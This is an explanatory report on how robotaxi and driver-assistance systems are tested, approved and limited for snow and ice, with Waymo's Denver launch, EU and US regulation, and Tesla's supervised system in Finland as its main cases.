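As with a temperature threshold, the decision to pause depends on how likely the hazard is and how much worse being caught in it would be than pausing. If being caught is ten times as bad as pausing, the company should pause whenever the chance is above 10%. When the forecast chance is just above 10%, about nine pauses in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary, but pausing will still have been the right decision. In judging how bad being caught would be, the company should include delays to other traffic and danger to people outside the car, which do not appear in its accounts.

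The company can also reduce both the number of stranded cars and the number of lost rides. Putting fewer cars on the road limits how many can be stranded, and shorter trips are easier to finish before ice forms. Closing only the bridges and hills loses fewer rides than closing the whole city. On a night with a 10% chance of ice, the company might sensibly keep the flat, salted main roads open, refuse trips that would end after the predicted freeze, and send empty cars back to the depot before then.

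## How winter limits are tested and approved

A company needs evidence that its cars drive safely on every surface it includes in the ODD, from salted main roads on a freezing night to slush and clear ice. Test tracks, simulators and public roads each supply part of that evidence. A track can offer plenty of ice but hardly any traffic, and city streets with heavy traffic usually have little ice.

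### Which surfaces and manoeuvres to test

The test team starts by listing surface states. A winter ODD might have ten: cold and dry, damp near freezing, wet and salted, frost, slush, loose snow, packed snow, packed snow polished by traffic, clear ice, and ice under a film of water. Excluding ice from the ODD doesn't shorten the list much, because the car still has to recognise ice and may have to drive on it to reach a stopping place.

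Suppose the team tests five manoeuvres (stopping on a straight road, stopping in a bend, changing lanes, steering around an obstacle and following a vehicle that brakes hard) on each of these surfaces, at three speeds and on two gradients, which makes 300 combinations. Testing each combination thirty times would take 9,000 runs. Even if a combination had no failures in thirty runs, the team could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence.

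Engineers often shorten such a programme by testing every pair of values at least once. Here that would take about 50 runs, since each of the ten surfaces must be tested with each of the five manoeuvres. This method finds faults that depend on two factors, but it could easily miss one that depends on three, such as a car sliding on ice in a bend on a descent. The team should therefore test slippery surfaces with every combination of gradient and manoeuvre, and use the shortcut only for factors such as street lighting.

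Tests also need surfaces where grip varies. The frozen bridge is a strip of ice between two stretches of good asphalt, and a half-shaded street may be icy under the left wheels only. A car that stops well on a uniform surface, such as a frozen lake, could still spin on that street.

### What a test track can show

On a track, the team can measure μ and compare the car's stopping distance with the calculated one. From 40 km/h, a car needs about 63 metres to brake to a stop at μ = 0.10 but only 52 metres at 0.12, so a small error in μ or a slight change in the ice can decide whether it passes. The team must therefore measure the grip with the car's own tyres before and after each series of runs, particularly as repeated sliding smooths the ice.

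In summer, engineers can test brakes and steering on wet basalt or ceramic tiles, which have grip close to that of packed snow or ice. They can't use the tiles to test whether the car recognises ice, because a camera or an infrared sensor pointed at a wet tile should detect water.

Recognising ice and driving on it need separate tests. If testers tell the software that the road is icy, a good stop shows only that the car can control its braking on ice. To test detection, they could lay out wet, salted and icy stretches in random order and count how many of the icy ones the car labels "wet". A final set of runs should test both together, with the car approaching at normal speed and with no advance information about the surface.

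### Simulation and the tyre model

A simulator can repeat a near-collision thousands of times with small changes, but the result depends on how it models the tyres. A widely used formula for the braking force is:

F = D × sin(C × arctan(Bκ − E × (Bκ − arctan(Bκ))))

Here κ is the amount of slip, D is the maximum force (μ times the load on the tyre), and B, C and E set the shape of the curve. The easy way to simulate ice is to keep the shape measured on dry asphalt and reduce D. The simulated tyre then has the right maximum grip but may reach it at the wrong amount of slip, which would make the simulated anti-lock brakes behave differently from the real ones. This method works less well for loose snow, because an asphalt curve does not reproduce the wedge of snow that a locked wheel can push up, which helps it stop.

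The team has to validate the model separately for each surface. It can do this by fitting the model to one set of track runs and using it to predict the stopping distances and paths in other runs. If the simulator uses μ = 0.15 where the road offers 0.10, every braking distance will be a third too short, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

### Driving with a human at the wheel

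Public roads present situations that a test team would not think to build. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025), Koopman gives The Verge the example of a stop sign mostly covered by snow. A person who can see a third of the sign recognizes it, but software that has never trained on partly hidden signs may not.

With a human at the wheel, the company can collect such cases without relying on software it has not yet validated. However, a careful driver takes over before the car slides, so the record shows the takeover but not what the software would have done. The team can replay the scene in a simulator, but the result then depends on the tyre model again.

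The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) describes a service in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, where May Mobility's vans drive themselves about 60% of the time. During a snowstorm on 9 December 2025, humans did all the driving. Miles driven by humans can supply images of snow for training, but they are not evidence that the software can drive in snow.

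After supervised driving, the company can release the system in stages. For a winter ODD, the stages should be defined by road surface. The company might start with salted wet roads below 0 °C, then add ploughed streets in light snow, then packed snow at low speed, and clear ice last, if at all. Before each stage, it should write down which results would require a return to the previous one.

### How few miles are informative

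If crashes occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the number of crash-free miles a company needs to show that the rate is below *r*, at 95% confidence, is about:

n = 3 / r

Suppose the target is fewer than one injury crash per million miles on snow. Showing that a fleet meets it takes 3 million crash-free miles on snow. If *r* is the target crash rate per mile and *s* is the share of all driving that is on snow, the fleet has to cover 3 / (*r* × *s*) miles in total. At a share of 5%, that is 60 million miles. For a surface that accounts for one mile in 200, such as ice, the same target requires 600 million miles.

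Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is less than half that distance. Its safety analysis of those miles covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. These are warm cities where far fewer than one mile in 200 is icy, so the record, though impressive, is little evidence of how safely the cars drive on ice.

Waymo's development data also includes few miles on snow. Robert Chen, the company's product lead for weather, told Hawkins that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. In October 2025 the company reported a total of "tens of thousands of miles" in diverse snowy conditions. If the total were 50,000 miles with no injury crashes, it would show only that the injury crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles.

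Most miles driven in snow are uneventful. A car that has to brake hard once every 10,000 miles would do so five times in 50,000 miles of snow. A test driver on a frozen lake could make five hard stops in half an hour. Track tests therefore provide evidence about braking and steering much faster than road driving does.

Every icy stretch tests a car's ability to detect ice, even if the car never brakes. If the car carries a separate reference sensor, a few thousand icy stretches are enough to estimate how often its detection system misclassifies ice as water. A company that has driven 50,000 miles on winter roads could publish that estimate long before it has enough data for a meaningful crash rate in snow.

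### Waymo's snow programme

Waymo (2017) dates its first cold-weather tests to 2012 and announced winter testing in Michigan. Its current cold-weather programme tests the sixth generation of its driving system, the Waymo Driver.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) gives the fullest description. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, with heating elements and a cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. Hawkins adds that tiny wipers clear snow from the lidar on the roof. According to Waymo, the software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road. When it detects less traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking, and shares what it has found with other cars in the same city.

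Waymo drove regularly in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, including Truckee, California. On closed courses, it made cars lose traction on ice. It also simulated rare events, such as snow in New Orleans in the winter of 2024–25, so its engineers could keep working after the thaw.

The programme therefore includes nearly every kind of test described above. However, Waymo gives no results in its account. It doesn't state how much clear ice the software labels correctly, how low μ was on the closed courses or how closely the simulated tyres matched real ones. An outsider can judge that the approach is sensible but can't tell whether it has worked.

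Some of the public evidence is weak. Chen told Hawkins that the system already in service could handle black ice, and cited sub-zero temperatures in Austin the previous winter. Cold weather does not show that the cars met ice or braked on it. Metzger's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* quotes a less optimistic view of sensors in general from Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines, who called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

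In July 2025, David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told Boston officials that the company had not yet validated its system for fully driverless operation in "things like snow and standing snow on the ground", according to the Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver*. Waymo's company bulletins, *From the road* (2025) in November 2025 and *From the road* (2026) on 5 February 2026, both described validation for snow and ice as continuing.

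### From a snowless winter to paying passengers

Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025 with employees in the driver's seat. The city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, and by March about a dozen cars had driven in hardly any snow there. Denver had looked like a good place to finish winter testing because it usually gets about 57 inches (145 centimetres) of snow a year. The Denver Gazette also notes that melted snow refreezes on the city's roads at night, forming ice that is hard to see.

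Waymo did find snow elsewhere, and in March 2026 it released videos from Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes a car in the Philadelphia footage driving along a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow. Conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit were tougher. The cars in Philadelphia still had a person at the wheel. Videos that a company selects can show that its cars are able to drive in snow, but not how often they fail.

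The Denver release then went ahead in summer. Waymo announced on 8 July, in *From the road* (2026), that driverless trips would soon start for employees only. Metzger (2026), in *We tried Denver’s new Waymo self-driving taxis*, describes how employees moved from the driver's seat to the passenger seat before the cars finally drove empty. In late August, Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver “soon”* that dozens of cars had been carrying employees for more than a month. Public rides began on 1 September, but only selected users of the app could book at first, according to Prentzel (2026) in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Waymo planned to start with dozens of cars, away from freeways and the airport, and to grow to hundreds.

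These stages limited who was in the car, how many cars there were and where they went. None of them depended on snow, and all took place in warm months, so they are good evidence for driving in Denver in summer but not in winter.

TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that Denver is Waymo's first commercial city with substantial snowfall. Nashville, until then its coldest, gets less than five inches a year. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, but it had previously said that they are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate. Stopping is reasonable in a hailstorm, but on an icy road the car may not be able to stop safely, and the ice may last all night.

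As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a Waymo driving in Denver snow without a human on board. Driverless trips there began only in July, so none took place the previous winter. *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (Axios, 2026) mentions that the cars have heated sensors and other technology for snow and ice. The Colorado Sun reported before the launch that Waymo planned to operate during Denver's winter months. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that driverless testing had begun in October in Detroit, which is also snowy, so the first evidence of driverless operation in snow could come from either city.

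Waymo has not published a numerical winter limit. In October 2025 it promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate" in local conditions, but gave no temperature, snow depth or friction coefficient. Its launch announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), mentions neither snow nor any weather limit. A passenger in Denver therefore can't tell in advance whether a given snowfall will stop the service.

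### Who sets the limit in Europe

Waymo could start in Denver without asking a regulator to approve its snow limit, but it will need that approval in Munich, where it planned to begin mapping in autumn 2026 and start service in late 2027.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 covers the type approval of automated driving systems. TNW explains that the definition of the ODD in Article 2(16) explicitly includes environmental restrictions. Annex II requires the vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the ODD boundary and reach a minimal risk condition. The approval therefore covers the weather limit, and the manufacturer can't simply relax it when a snowstorm comes.

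The law leaves the manufacturer to propose an ODD, and the authority has to decide whether the evidence supports it. A manufacturer that excludes snow and ice altogether would have much less to prove, but it would need to show that the car detects them in time. Two engineers may interpret a limit such as "no icy roads" differently, so the examiner should ask for the measurement behind it and for the results near the boundary.

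Small-series approval also caps the number of fully automated vehicles at 1,500 a year across the whole EU, according to a figure TNW cites from the German authority. The cap limits how many cars a mistake about ice could affect, but it does not replace testing them on ice.

The UN regulation of June 2026 on automated driving systems would extend prior approval to more countries. Under the treaty that European countries use for such regulations, governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation is very unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026. Under the regulation, as in the EU, a manufacturer's description of the ODD may not include a useful number for ice unless the approving authority insists on one.

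### Who sets it in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, checks them afterwards, while they are in use. In Europe, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, an authority examines a vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the recall after the Texas flood, NHTSA received a description of the defect only after a car had driven into the water. The equivalent for ice would be a winter limit that NHTSA first examines after a crash.

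States can require companies to get permission before operating on their roads, as California does. In 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules for driverless deployment that required manufacturers to identify common conditions their vehicles cannot handle reliably. The rules gave snow and black ice as examples. The resulting permit can still be vague. Drive Pilot's, for example, has a general exclusion for weather that affects performance.

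A robotaxi company in California also needs permits from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers. Waymo obtained four of these between July 2019 and August 2023, the last for full driverless deployment. Like the release in Denver, the sequence moved from cars with a human driver to cars without one. A regulator could create a similar sequence of permits for winter surfaces, but one in California has less reason to do so than one in Minnesota.

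Colorado leaves more to the company. A 2017 state law allows an automated driving system to drive without special permission if it can comply with every state and federal law that applies to its driving. Traffic law generally requires drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, so sliding through a red light on ice would count against the company. But traffic law governs how a car drives and sets no minimum road grip for operating, so Waymo largely decides its own winter limit in Denver.

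### Tesla's supervised system in Finland

The northern European case that has attracted attention in 2026 concerns a driver assistance system, Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It steers, brakes and accelerates, but RDW stresses that a car using it is not self-driving. The driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they are ready to take it again immediately.

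After examining Tesla's driver assistance system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads, RDW granted it a provisional type approval, valid at first only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries may recognise such an approval before the EU as a whole decides. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, recognised it in November. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the decision allowed Tesla to start using the system on Finnish roads immediately. Tesla had made several changes to win regulators' acceptance, most notably removing references to autonomous driving.

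A Nordic regulator could reasonably object that evidence from the Netherlands, where winters are mild, may not apply to Finnish ice. RDW's explanation of the approval describes driver monitoring at length but does not mention snow or ice. Evidence from American winters does not resolve the objection, because RDW warns that the American and European software versions are not directly comparable.

The counterargument is that a driver is watching. A driver can see snow and switch the system off, and many drivers in Finland have long experience of ice. This argument is strong for snow-covered roads but weaker for clear ice, which the driver may not see any better than the car does. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 33 metres in that time, which is enough to cross the frozen bridge. If the system brakes or steers too hard there, the car may start to slide before the driver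 can respond.

Finnish or Swedish regulators could reasonably require this system to pass the same tests as an automated system, at least for control on low grip. They might check how it behaves when the left and right wheels have different grip, whether it slows down below freezing, and whether it switches itself off mid-bend when the stability control intervenes. They need not require it to recognise every patch of ice without help. A condition such as "only on dry or wet roads" would be easier to justify for this system than a temperature lockout, because the driver can apply it.

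Member states may soon vote on an approval for the whole EU. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. If the vote succeeds, the approval will be valid in every member state, so the same document will cover both winter roads in Lapland and summer roads in Portugal. It would still be an approval for driver assistance, and would not show that a car can drive itself on ice without supervision.

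### Published numbers or the company's judgement

Developers have a serious argument for keeping winter limits flexible. Chen told Hawkins that Waymo may pause service when roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home, and that the same snow can stop one city and barely slow another. A city with many ploughs can clear five centimetres in an hour, while one without them may leave it until the thaw. PhillyVoice reports that Waymo is learning "how each city responds to snow", and a single snow-depth limit for all cities would not reflect what it learns.

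A published limit can also become outdated. New tyres or software may let a car handle packed snow that its predecessor could not, and a company that has to wait months for permission to change the limit will keep cars off roads they could drive safely. Conversely, once a company has announced that it drives on roads with grip as low as μ = 0.20, customers may expect it to do so on a night when its staff would prefer to stop at 0.25.

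The number of people who stay home is a poor measure of road grip, because traffic looks normal on a night when only a few bridges have frost. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that Waymo would follow local guidance on when weather should keep all drivers off the road. Such guidance, like storm warnings, covers blizzards but may not cover frost.

Flexible judgement is also hard to check. If a company changes its limit from night to night and says only that it monitors conditions in real time, regulators and passengers cannot tell whether it has become less cautious in order to carry more people. After a crash, an investigator would have to reconstruct which conditions the company considered acceptable that night.

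A numerical limit also has to measure the right thing. Humans drive May Mobility's vans when the temperature is below 0 °F (about −18 °C), because the sensors are not rated for colder weather. Anyone can check this limit with a thermometer, and it is sound for the hardware. It would be almost exactly wrong as a limit for ice, because it allows automated driving at −1 °C, when ice is slipperiest.

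Publishing an outer limit would answer most of the developers' objections. A company could state, for instance, that its cars never exceed 25 km/h on ice, avoid icy gradients above 2%, and stay in the depot if the sensor that recognises ice has failed. It could still stop service earlier when a city's ploughs are late or the forecast is bad. It would publish a new version of the limit with each change to the tyres, sensors or software, and give the regulator the supporting test results, including the share of ice the car failed to detect. Competitors would learn little from the speed limit, and the detailed thresholds could stay confidential.
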